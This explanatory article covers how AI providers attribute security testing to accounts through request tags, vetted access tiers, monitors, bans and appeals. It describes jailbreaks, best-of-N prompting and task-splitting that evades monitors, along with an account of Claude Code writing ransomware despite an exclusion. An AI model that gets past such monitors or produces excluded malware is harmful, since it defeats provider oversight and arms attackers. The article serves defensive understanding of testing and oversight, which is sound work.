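# Testing AI systems under a registered identity: accounts, request tags and the case against anonymous testing

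## What is attributable testing of AI systems?

Attributable testing means probing an AI system for safety or security flaws from an account that the system's provider can trace to a particular tester. A provider is a company that runs an AI model and offers it through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Testers and attackers look for the same weaknesses, so they send many of the same requests. A registered account, sometimes with a tag on each request that identifies the sender, helps the provider distinguish testers from attackers.

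Suppose a tester logs in to an account registered in her own name and asks OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for CVE-2025-55182, a publicly catalogued vulnerability in the web framework React. She wants to check that her company's fix works, but an attacker could type the same request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 7, 2026) shows the answers that different accounts would get. On a default account, OpenAI's safeguards flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, or the model declined and offered substitutes such as a version scanner. On an account vetted through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, the same model wrote a vulnerable demonstration server, the exploit to run against it and a set of instructions.

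A follow-up request to run the exploit against a live internet domain went beyond what that vetting allowed, and GPT‑5.5 declined it. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI was previewing with specialized users under stronger verification, built the attack and tested it by breaking into a local test server. OpenAI chose these examples and published only one or two answers for each, so they show how the company intends the system to work but provide little evidence of how reliably it does.

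The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to patch a program or from someone about to break into it. By May, OpenAI was making wider access depend on greater certainty about who the user was, what the target was and whether the work was authorized. Registration mostly helps with identity. The follow-up prompt about the live domain didn't indicate who owned the domain or whether the owner had given permission, and a name on the account would not have supplied that information.

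### Three kinds of testing

The same account systems handle three activities that are easy to confuse because they all produce traffic that looks alarming. They differ in what the tester attacks and whose permission the tester needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a separate channel for each.

One is testing a model's safeguards, usually called red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. In computer security, the term referred to a group with permission to imitate an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that AI researchers also use it for outsiders who may have no explicit consent. Much of this work is a search for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood on November 26, 2026, prohibits jailbreaking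 Claude without Anthropic's prior authorization. One way to get authorization is through Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Accepted testers try to get past Anthropic's classifiers, automated systems that score requests or responses for signs of misuse, and to extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. A new jailbreak that works across the whole range of questions can earn up to $35,000. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic gives them free access to the model under a separate name that they may use only for authorized red teaming.

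Testing the provider's software and infrastructure is closer to ordinary security research. Testers examine the website, apps and servers for flaws, typically something like a way to read another customer's files. Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 7, 2026 covers this work and expressly excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Jailbreaks belong in the separate model-safety program, which in turn refers testers who find software flaws, such as one in a database, to the software program.

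In the remaining activity, the model is the tool and the target belongs to somebody else. For example, a penetration tester hired to break into a bank's network before criminals do might ask Claude to help write the exploit. The relevant permission is the bank's. Anthropic allows security work on systems that the user owns or operates, on systems whose owner has authorized it, and within the scope of an authorized bounty program or disclosure policy. The model may still refuse such work, so Anthropic also runs the *Cyber Verification Program*. As of October 6, 2026, the program offered approved users three tiers of reduced refusals, which let them do security work that the model would otherwise block. Some acts, including denial-of-service attacks, are off limits in every tier.

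The bank can authorize the tester to attack its own network, but not to jailbreak Claude in the process. Anthropic's approval of the tester likewise doesn't authorize an attack on anyone's network.

### Accounts, organizations and keys

A provider can connect a request to a tester through the account used to send it. A company uses a model through an API under a customer account, which OpenAI calls an API organization. *Managing projects in the API platform*, an undated OpenAI help page, describes how an organization is divided into projects, each with its own members, limits, usage records and keys. A key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to show that it may use the account. Some keys belong to people, and others belong to service accounts, which represent a piece of software rather than an individual.

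Anthropic's developer platform, the Claude Console, has workspaces, which correspond to OpenAI's projects. According to Anthropic, a person's Claude account and Claude Console account count as separate organizations, and approval for security work in one does not carry over to the other. If a tester passes verification on her Claude account but runs her tests from her Console account, she will not have the adjusted access she applied for.

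Providers often cannot see clearly which individuals are using a model through an organization's account. If a company builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API, thousands of its customers may reach the model through one key. OpenAI therefore offers a safety identifier, a request tag (a field or header that identifies who sent a request, or under which program) for the individual end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifier but does not require it, and tells developers to hash the username or email address first, which means running it through a function that always turns the same input into the same scrambled string. The identifier lets OpenAI block one end user instead of the whole organization, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*.

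The rules also apply to the account. A usage policy lists what people may and may not do with a model, and the terms of service are the legal contract. Longpre and colleagues explained that breaching the policy also breaches the terms, and a company can respond by closing the account or going to court. Anthropic also lists milder steps, such as warning a user or limiting how often they can use the model.

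### Identification, authentication, attribution, authorization

Knowing who is testing a system means knowing at least four separate facts, and a provider can know any one of them without knowing the next. Discussions of registered testing often treat them as a single fact.

Identification is a claim about who is sending a request. The digital identity *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "claimed identity" for personal details that a person has declared but nobody has checked. A request tag can also be an unchecked claim. In October 2025, Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, noticed that honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks) were receiving requests with headers that presented the sender as a bug bounty hunter called "plusultra". The requests may have been genuine, since some of the honeypots were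 inside corporate networks that a bug bounty program might cover. But Ullrich notes in *X-Request-Purpose* (2025) that anybody can send such a header.

Under NIST's definition, a person authenticates by proving control of something bound to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. This links a request to the account but may not link it to a particular person. If three testers share the key to one service account, all their requests are authentic, but none identifies which tester wrote it. If a thief copies the key, the thief's requests pass the same check.

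Attribution means linking an action to the person or organization responsible for it. *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011), an essay on internet attacks, distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the machine's location and the individual who is answerable, and shows that different purposes call for different answers. To stop a flood of junk traffic, a defender needs only the addresses of the attacking machines, but needs them immediately, while prosecution requires finding a person and can take months. Clark and Landau also warn that when an attack is routed through somebody else's computer, the owner looks guilty but is really another victim. The same distinctions apply to AI accounts. A provider can cut off misuse by acting on the account alone, but to hold somebody responsible it has to know who was using the account.

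Authorization is permission to perform a specified kind of test on a specified system. A researcher who jailbreaks Claude from an account in her own name and publishes the result under that name makes the test easy to attribute to her, but she still breaks Anthropic's policy if the company never agreed to the test.

In computing, "authorize" has a narrower meaning. NIST uses it to mean deciding to grant access, usually automatically and based on a person's attributes. A system can therefore let people do things they don't have permission to do. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes an example its author found by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, blocked his question about git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. He registered with the Cyber Verification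 Program, and a few days later Anthropic approved him for "dual-use cybersecurity activities", with ransomware excluded. Claude Code then wrote ransomware for him despite the exclusion. This is one person's experience, from before Anthropic reorganized the program into tiers, but it shows that an account's ability to do something is poor evidence that its holder has permission to do it.

Identity verification checks that an account holder is the person or business they claim to be, and normally happens once, at enrollment. It strengthens later attribution, but doesn't help establish that the testing is authorized unless the provider also asks what the tester plans to attack and who agreed to it.

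### Known to whom?

Testers can be anonymous, pseudonymous or named, with many degrees in between. These terms mean little unless we specify who knows the tester's identity, because a tester may be anonymous to the public but fully identified to the provider.

It is hard to stay completely anonymous to the provider of a commercial model. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that prominent models, unlike search engines, require accounts, and an account usually comes with an email address and a means of payment. Even without those, requests arrive from a network address, and Clark and Landau cautioned that an investigator can often trace an address to a person with some effort. For apps that admit visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI suggests tagging them with a session ID. This is about as anonymous as a tag can be, because it links only the requests of one session.

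A pseudonym is a stable name that links a person's actions to one another without revealing who the person is. According to Clark and Landau, a good pseudonym should be hard for others to connect to the real person, and nobody else should be able to take it over. A hashed safety identifier only partly meets the first condition, since anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. Still, it lets a provider recognize a returning user, which may be enough to block abuse.

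Often a third party holds the information that links an identifier to a person. OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to many providers' models, accepts an identifier for each end user. When a provider requires one, OpenRouter sends a hashed version and keeps the original. Bounty platforms play a similar role. A tester in Anthropic's software program must open accounts with an email alias from HackerOne, the company that hosts the program, and must put her HackerOne handle on her requests. Anthropic's logs show that handle, while HackerOne knows the real address it forwards her mail to. Anthropic promises not to disclose her name and contact details without her consent unless the law requires it. It will also credit her publicly if she wishes, so her legal name can appear in the acknowledgments for work logged under her handle.

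At the named end of the range, individual applicants to the Cyber Verification Program must have a government photo ID ready, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. This identifies the tester to Anthropic but not to the public, although a court could demand the information Anthropic holds, or a thief could steal it.

### A habit borrowed from software security

The practice is older than today's chatbots. Companies that invite strangers to attack their websites have to sort authorized test traffic from real attacks in their logs, a task called deconfliction. Bounty programs therefore ask testers to mark their activity. *Understanding testing requirements*, a help page from the bounty platform Intigriti, says that some programs want an email alias or a custom header on every request, and that testers who ignore the instructions risk suspension. HackerOne also lists other measures, such as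 dedicated network addresses for testers' traffic and vetting of the testers.

On an ordinary website, a tester's mark need not change how the server responds. Ullrich advised defenders to treat a request with a bounty header exactly like one without it. AI providers adopted the same tools, and they can also use them to change the answers a recognized tester gets, as OpenAI did with the React exploit. For the tester who wanted to check her company's repair, this is the reason to register. But a vetted account is unsuitable for testing what GPT‑5.5 would give a stranger, because the model would have refused the stranger's request.

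Whether testers should make themselves identifiable therefore depends on how much attribution benefits the tester and the provider, and on how much it reduces the tester's privacy and the value of the test.

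## How do AI providers trace activity to an account, and what happens when it is flagged?

A provider trying to stop misuse needs to know whether a request is dangerous and whether the same sender has been making others like it. Software can classify a single request by its content alone. To detect a pattern of behavior, the provider has to link requests to one another through accounts, API keys and safety identifiers.

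### How a request gets flagged

When a tester sends GPT-6 Astra a jailbreak meant to extract a working exploit, the model may refuse. Her message also goes through a separate two-tier monitoring system, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September. A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the response using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. If these classifiers suggest that harmful content is coming, the answer pauses for another check, then resumes or stops.

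The system doesn't catch all misuse. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which had the same two tiers, OpenAI reported that the monitor caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases in a test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI deliberately made the set hard by mixing borderline conversations from real traffic with synthetic ones, so we can't infer what share of real misuse gets through. It gave no false alarm rate alongside these figures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks worked across many requests. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

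Running a second language model over every step of a long task is slow and expensive, so researchers are interested in cheaper monitors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on more than a million labeled pieces of agent activity. The classifier reads the monitored model's activations at every token (a word or part of a word). It caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in the test data, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. With an extra processor, it slowed the system's output by 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

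They set the alarm to go off on at most 5% of harmless sessions. That is reasonable for research, but a provider that punished people for every alarm could wrongly punish them for up to 50 of every 1,000 harmless sessions. At this stage, a provider would do better to treat an alarm as a reason to look again, which is roughly how OpenAI uses its first tier.

### From flags to a restriction

Flags also count against the account. OpenAI says that accounts reaching certain thresholds of biological or cybersecurity risk may receive deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. Reviewers can act on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, if they see signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply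 for vetted access, restrict the most capable models, or suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI can apply a more conservative setting to accounts it considers higher risk, which makes GPT-6 Astra refuse most of the dual-use security work it would normally do. A tester whose account has this setting is no longer testing the product that other people use.

A user may first notice a delay. In June 2026, OpenAI explained that its extra safety checks could start because of the content of one request or a high volume of recent requests that looked risky. In the second case, the checks may run on every request from the account, so a tester who spends the morning on jailbreaks may wait longer for help with a spreadsheet in the afternoon. The checks are temporary, but new risky activity extends them. OpenAI also planned to apply them across ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, so activity in one could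 slow down the other on the same account. OpenAI says that seeing a notice about these checks does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

These arrangements change quickly. As of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, Codex could reroute requests that looked like cyber misuse to GPT-5.2, an older model. Only the latest test version of one Codex app told users when this happened, although OpenAI promised to add the message to the others within days. A tester could therefore have attributed GPT-5.2's answers to a newer model. By June, Codex let users choose whether to retry with a weaker model, and OpenAI said this control would not switch models without telling the user.

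OpenAI publishes two sets of rules for its API. The general rules, as of November 2026, mainly concern biology and chemistry. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model.

If a company tags its end users with safety identifiers, OpenAI can act against an individual user. A mild measure is to delay streaming, so that instead of seeing an answer as the model writes it, the user sees it afterward, and only if it passes a check. After what OpenAI calls a "high confidence policy violation", it blocks the identifier. Every later request carrying that identifier returns an error, and OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock one.

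The cybersecurity rules apply to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of November 2026, an organization whose suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold may temporarily lose access to the model, and its requests return an error with the code cyber_policy. Customers who need access back "before the 7-day period ends" can contact support. These seven days are apparently how long the organization goes without access, whereas in the general process they are the time a company has to fix the problem before it loses access. An organization flagged under the cybersecurity rules may therefore not get a week to fix the problem first.

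OpenAI does not explain why it treats cybersecurity and biology differently. A plausible reason is that ordinary security work often resembles an attack. OpenAI says it is still calibrating its cybersecurity checks and that they will sometimes catch legitimate research, and a mistaken block does less damage if it expires after a week. Fewer customers have a legitimate need for the riskiest biology, so OpenAI may think a permanent block is less likely to hurt an innocent customer in that field.

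### One tester among 500 users

Consider a company that runs a chatbot for 500 people on OpenAI's API. One of the 500 spends her days trying to jailbreak it, perhaps at the company's request, since OpenAI itself recommends that developers red-team their applications. Say that the other 499 users send 20 requests a day each and the tester sends 300. The classifiers flag half of hers and, by mistake, one in a thousand of everybody else's. (The numbers are invented for the example.)

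Without identifiers, OpenAI sees one organization that sends about 10,300 requests a day and collects about 160 flags, which could come from one person or from 160. OpenAI can't single out the tester, so it acts against the organization. With identifiers, 150 of the flags share one scrambled string, and the other ten or so are scattered among the remaining users. Under the November 2026 rules, the company could expect the following.

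| | Biology or chemistry jailbreaks | Cybersecurity jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | Errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past the stated period, usually seven days, all 500 users lose the model. | OpenAI may cut off all 500 users temporarily. |
| One identifier per user | OpenAI may block the tester's identifier permanently. The other 499 carry on. | After human review and warnings, OpenAI may cut off the tester temporarily. The other 499 carry on. |

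The human review and warnings in the last cell come from OpenAI's rule about individual users. Its rule about cutting off a whole organization over cybersecurity includes no assurance of either, so a company without identifiers risks losing more and has less reason to expect notice.

Identifiers protect the company only if it uses them consistently. They don't carry over from one API or session to another, so a company that tags its text requests has to tag its voice sessions separately. It also has to keep its own record of which person each identifier belongs to and stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Even then, the whole organization can lose access after repeated violations.

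An identifier also doesn't show that the tester has permission, so her 150 flags look the same whether the company hired her or she is an intruder. If her work includes biology, her choice of identifier is especially important, because OpenAI cannot restore an identifier once it is blocked.

### Why one request is not enough

So far, the flags have come from requests that looked suspicious individually. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes a harder case, in which a user combines permissible steps across several sessions, accounts or products into something harmful. On Monday, somebody preparing a break-in might ask how a login system works, on Tuesday for help with an error message, and on Wednesday for a small networking script. Thousands of programmers ask for the same things every day, and a monitor that doesn't keep a record of earlier days' requests will have a hard time telling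 the attacker from the rest.

For *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), researchers wrote difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models consistently refuse. They then simulated an attacker, who could also use weaker models, and a defender, who could follow a user's queries across separate conversations. Breaking a forbidden task into smaller questions worked better for the attacker than the best jailbreaks the researchers tested, including multi-turn ones.

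As a defense, the researchers also built a "stateful" monitor, which takes earlier inputs into account and looks for harmful clusters among them. It reduced misuse, but attackers who split up their tasks could still often get past it. A history is therefore necessary for catching this kind of misuse, but not sufficient. *Magnet* (2026) addresses the same problem by looking for misuse in the capability that accumulates across sessions.

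Repetition can also reveal a jailbreaking attempt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A monitor that checks a single variation may detect little wrong, but the whole series is unmistakable. Automated red teaming often works the same way, so an honest tester's history may look more suspicious than that of a careful malicious user.

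Activity is harder to track when it is spread over several accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives some idea of how investigators link them. In one case, OpenAI banned a small set of ChatGPT accounts that were writing emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland, while Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's network address. OpenAI concluded from this that the operators were probably in mainland China.

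In another case, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, all involved in a romance scam that it thought very likely came from Cambodia. A few of the users were easier to identify because they had given their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

In both cases, OpenAI's investigators looked at what the accounts did, when, and in which language, and OpenAI does not report relying on a name given at registration. The investigators hedged their conclusions accordingly, since each of these signals also fits many innocent people. Many security researchers use VPNs, for example, and colleagues who run the same test suite from several accounts could easily look like a coordinated group.

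### What zero data retention changes

Somebody has to store the history, and many businesses don't want their AI provider to do it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it necessary to prevent harm. The logs may include prompts, responses and the classifiers' results. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and responses.

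OpenAI partly makes up for the missing logs by acting sooner. It applies additional measures to individual requests from organizations with zero data retention, so a suspicious request may fail immediately, sometimes in the middle of an answer. It can still restrict an identifier or a whole organization that crosses a threshold, which suggests that it keeps some count of flags after the text is gone. But if somebody splits a task into ten requests and none of them raises a flag, the count stays at zero and OpenAI has no text to review. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks become visible only across several (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026).

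Anthropic had responded to the same problem by insisting on logs. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from business customers who otherwise had zero data retention. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. (Some providers also make retention a condition of vetted access for security work, which is a separate matter.)

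Many regulated businesses could not accept this rule, and OpenAI saw an opportunity. On August 19, it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's policy. In September, Anthropic announced its own system, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

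OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs both let conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, and both use automated systems to search them for patterns without showing the text to the provider's staff. When activity is flagged, OpenAI receives a limited signal with its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can share more if it wants to appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, emphasizes that its flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic's system analyzes a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen customer credentials.

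At the time of the announcements, OpenAI was testing its system with early customers, and Anthropic planned to introduce its own in phases later in the fall. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Neither announcement included measurements of how much misuse these systems catch.

This could be an improvement for an employee who tests models at such a company. The person reviewing her flagged jailbreaks may be a colleague on the security team, who can ask her manager whether the work was authorized. A reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic would have a much harder time finding out.

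### Warnings, bans and appeals

Anthropic finds violations through its own detection systems and reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Its published enforcement rules are shorter than OpenAI's. Anthropic warns API customers based on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account", so in the example of the 500 users, the tester's flags would count toward a warning for the whole company. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for other breaches of its terms, or for being created in a country it doesn't serve.

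A banned user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. When Anthropic puts an organization on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review from the screen that appears at login.

As of November 2026, OpenAI tells users to appeal a warning, suspension or closure through the link in the email about that decision, and API customers with a cybersecurity restriction to contact support. For a repeatedly blocked request, OpenAI asks for the exact safety message, the model, the date and time with time zone, the request ID if there is one, and a short description of the task. Few people could remember all of this, so testers have good reason to keep their own log.

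Explaining the work on appeal may not always get a warning lifted. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a penetration tester with 12 years' experience describes two warnings. OpenAI lifted the first after the tester appealed and explained the work. It upheld the second, although the tester says all the work was on authorized systems and doesn't know what triggered the warning. In another thread, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, someone replying suggested that work on a web page editor may have set off an automated detector, and cautioned that details of the detection may not always be available. These are complaints from individual users, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

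Anthropic's statistics cover far more cases but are hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), about 16 times the 690,000 it reported for the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. The ratio was about one for every 30 in the second half of 2025 (1,700 reversals and 52,000 appeals) and about one for every 24 in the second half of 2024 (1,500 reversals and 36,000 appeals, from an earlier edition of the statistics).

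The success rate of appeals therefore roughly tripled within half a year. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The mix of cases may also have changed, since the total combines bans for misuse with bans for creating an account in an unsupported country. The one-in-ten success rate can't be taken as the error rate for all bans, because there were only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. The published totals don't separate out security testers, so a tester can't use them to estimate how likely she is to lose her account or get it back.

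### What the providers keep private

OpenAI's public description of its safeguards summarizes a longer internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. For example, if OpenAI announced that it reviewed an account only after 20 flags in a week, some people would stay under 20 to avoid review. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both mention thresholds without giving numbers, and OpenAI adds that its thresholds vary between products and will keep changing.

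Secrecy about thresholds doesn't explain all the gaps in what providers publish. Anthropic could break down its bans by reason without helping anybody avoid one. OpenAI could publish how often its cybersecurity monitor flags harmless work and how often it catches dangerous work, as it already reports how often its models refuse harmless biology questions. It would also help to know how many flagged accounts a person reviews before they are restricted, because OpenAI promises manual review only "in certain cases".

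Without such figures, a tester can't tell beforehand whether a week of authorized jailbreaking is likely to lead to a delay, a warning or a ban. If she loses the account, she may never learn which request led to the ban.

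## How do registered test accounts and request tags work?

A tester who expects her work to set off alarms can label it in advance. She can open an account that she uses only for testing, send her traffic from a known network address, or add a line with her name to every request. Some of these labels are hard to fake, but anyone can type a false name into a request.

### Marks at each layer

HackerOne groups the marks by the layer of the system where a defender sees them. The first is the application layer, where HackerOne gives every tester a forwarding email address. If she signs up for a website with it, the site's owner can find her account among the ordinary customers and switch on features for her to test. The mark covers everything she does while logged in, but many attacks start before login, when it doesn't apply.

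An HTTP header can fill that gap. Whenever a browser or other program sends a request to a web server, it includes lines of text called headers, which carry details such as the user's preferred language. A tester can add her own header, and HackerOne suggests "X-HackerOne-Research" followed by her username. A scanning tool can add this header to ten thousand requests automatically, but if she switches to another tool and forgets to configure it, the new tool's requests won't include the header.

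HackerOne's Gateway service sends testers' traffic through a VPN, so it reaches the target from dedicated IP addresses. The defender can recognize these addresses at the firewall without reading the requests, and can also use the traffic to see which parts of a system the testers have covered. In HackerOne's penetration testing product, testers can instead check in with their own IP address. If several testers share an address, the defender still needs the header or the account to tell them apart.

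Anthropic's software bounty rules of May 7, 2026 require testers to use a @wearehackerone.com email alias and include an X-HackerOne-Handle header in their requests. Anthropic says these identifiers help it investigate and confirm reports. For example, if a tester reports that she opened another customer's file, Anthropic can search its logs for her handle and find the request that opened it.

The rule already appeared in the disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports on the same day. It was one of several conditions under which Anthropic would generally presume that a researcher was acting in good faith. A tester who leaves out the header may therefore lose that presumption as well as a quick confirmation of her report.

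Anthropic's model safety bounty requires jailbreak testers to create a Claude Console account with their HackerOne email alias. Their requests are also marked by a model alias, a separate model name reserved for their red teaming. A tester can't forget to add it, because her program has to put it in the request to select the model. The model alias gives her access to Anthropic's latest and most advanced model, along with its live classifiers.

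A company can also give its red team a separate API project or key. OpenAI has let customers filter usage and costs by API key since August 4, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. If the red team has its own key, a manager who sees a sudden jump in traffic can check whether the testers caused it.

Testers don't always tag their requests. In an undated notice titled *Custom Header Required*, the financial technology company FIS told testers on the bounty platform Bugcrowd that it was "heavily enforcing" a new rule requiring them to send an X-Bug-Bounty header with their username during all testing. FIS wanted to separate test traffic from other traffic in its logs and reduce the risk that testing would disrupt its business. Testers who left out the header would face "a reduced payout of 75%", which probably means a 75% cut but could mean 75% of the usual amount. For a $20,000 bug, the highest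 reward in the program's listing, the tester would get $5,000 on the first reading and $15,000 on the second.

### Tags that open doors

The FIS header affects what the tester earns, but FIS doesn't suggest that its servers respond differently to requests that include it. Other tags change what the sender can reach.

Akamai, a company that delivers websites and protects them from attack, runs several sites for bounty hunters to practice on. Anybody can open the home page, but to see any other page a visitor must send a HackerOne username in a header called Akamai-Hack-H1, according to Akamai's *Hello, Hackers!*. The instructions give "MyCoolHackerName" as an example username and don't mention a password. One of the pages sends back a copy of the visitor's request, so testers can check that their tools are adding the headers they configured.

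A header like this keeps out people who arrive by accident, but not anyone who has read the instructions. That is fine for a site that exists to be attacked, but it would be a poor way to control access to a model that writes exploits, because attackers would soon learn the header and add it to their own requests. If a tag unlocks something dangerous, the provider has to check it against something the sender can't simply type.

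### OpenAI's access_programs.cyber field

OpenAI's tag for security work has such a check. A request to the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for developers, consists of named fields, such as one for the model and one for the prompt. An optional field called access_programs.cyber selects the access program under which the request should run. As of late 2026, OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists three possible values:

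- standard, which keeps the ordinary safeguards
- daybreak_blue, for the lower tier of Daybreak, as OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber program
- daybreak_red, for the higher tier, which includes models trained specifically for security work

Putting daybreak_red in a request has no effect unless OpenAI has approved the organization and somebody has switched on the tier for the project that the request comes from. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, only an owner of the whole API organization can switch it on, not a project owner. The organization's default project is never eligible. The tester must use a key from the enabled project, because the approval doesn't carry over to keys from the company's other projects.

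The separate project keeps the public from using a model with reduced refusals. Suppose a bank runs a customer chatbot on OpenAI's API and also has a security team. If the approval covered the whole organization, a customer might be able to get the chatbot to write malware. With separate projects, only the security team's key can unlock Daybreak. OpenAI also forbids its customers from using Daybreak for customer-facing products or passing it on to third parties.

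If a tester leaves the field out, the result depends on the model. For models before GPT-6.1 Terra, which was released on October 26, 2026, OpenAI applied the highest Daybreak tier available to the project. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard refusals unless the tester requests something else. The table below shows some combinations as of late 2026.

| Model | Daybreak in the project | Value of the field | Result |
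|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Blue enabled | Left out | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol | Blue enabled | standard | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Left out | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | daybreak_blue | Error 403 (access denied) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Red enabled | Left out | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Red enabled | A Daybreak tier | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | None | Left out | Error 403 |

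The change of default could easily mislead a tester. Suppose her script sends 200 security questions to GPT-6 Sol from a project with Daybreak Red and doesn't set the field. She changes the model name to GPT-6.1 Terra, runs the script again and gets far more refusals. She might conclude that Terra is more cautious, when she has compared one model with reduced refusals to another with standard refusals.

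She can avoid this by setting the field on every request, as OpenAI recommends for customers who want predictable behavior. She should also save the corresponding field in each response. That field is "null" when a request falls back to standard safeguards because the project has no Daybreak access, and "standard" when the request explicitly asked for them. An unexpected "null" is a sign that the approval she expected did not apply.

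A tester who wants GPT-5.6 Cyber has to name that model as well as set daybreak_red, because the field doesn't select the model. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI tells testers to set daybreak_blue even if their organization has approval for Red.

Some older ways of accessing Daybreak combine the two choices in a single name. When OpenAI introduced the tiers on August 7, 2026, it also released the model aliases gpt-daybreak-blue-latest and gpt-daybreak-red-latest. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, the Red alias points to GPT-5.6 Cyber by default and requires the same kind of approval. An alias that always points to the latest model is convenient for everyday work, but two runs of the same test a month apart may use different models. A tester who wants to repeat her results should name the exact model.

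Even with the right project and the right value, the result can depend on the organization's other approvals. In one version of its overview, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra keeps standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users. In a later version, it added that it can reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users whose organization is also approved for Red. Two testers with valid Blue access at different companies could therefore send identical requests and get different answers.

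Some safeguards also still apply to tagged requests. The model can still refuse a fully approved request, or the request can fail with the cyber_policy error, for instance if OpenAI's systems classify it as too ambiguous to complete safely.

### Anyone can send a header

A bounty header isn't tied to an approved project, so Ullrich couldn't tell whether the "plusultra" requests in his honeypots were genuine. The headers he listed in October 2025 gave that username twice, once in HackerOne's style and once in Bugcrowd's, and also included "X-Bug-Hunter: true" and "X-Request-Purpose: Research". A bounty hunter might have set up one scanner to meet several programs' requirements, but an attacker could easily have added the same headers.

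Ullrich still sees a practical use for the header, which lets the company know whom to contact if a scan starts causing trouble. It works well for this because an honest tester wants the company to be able to reach her.

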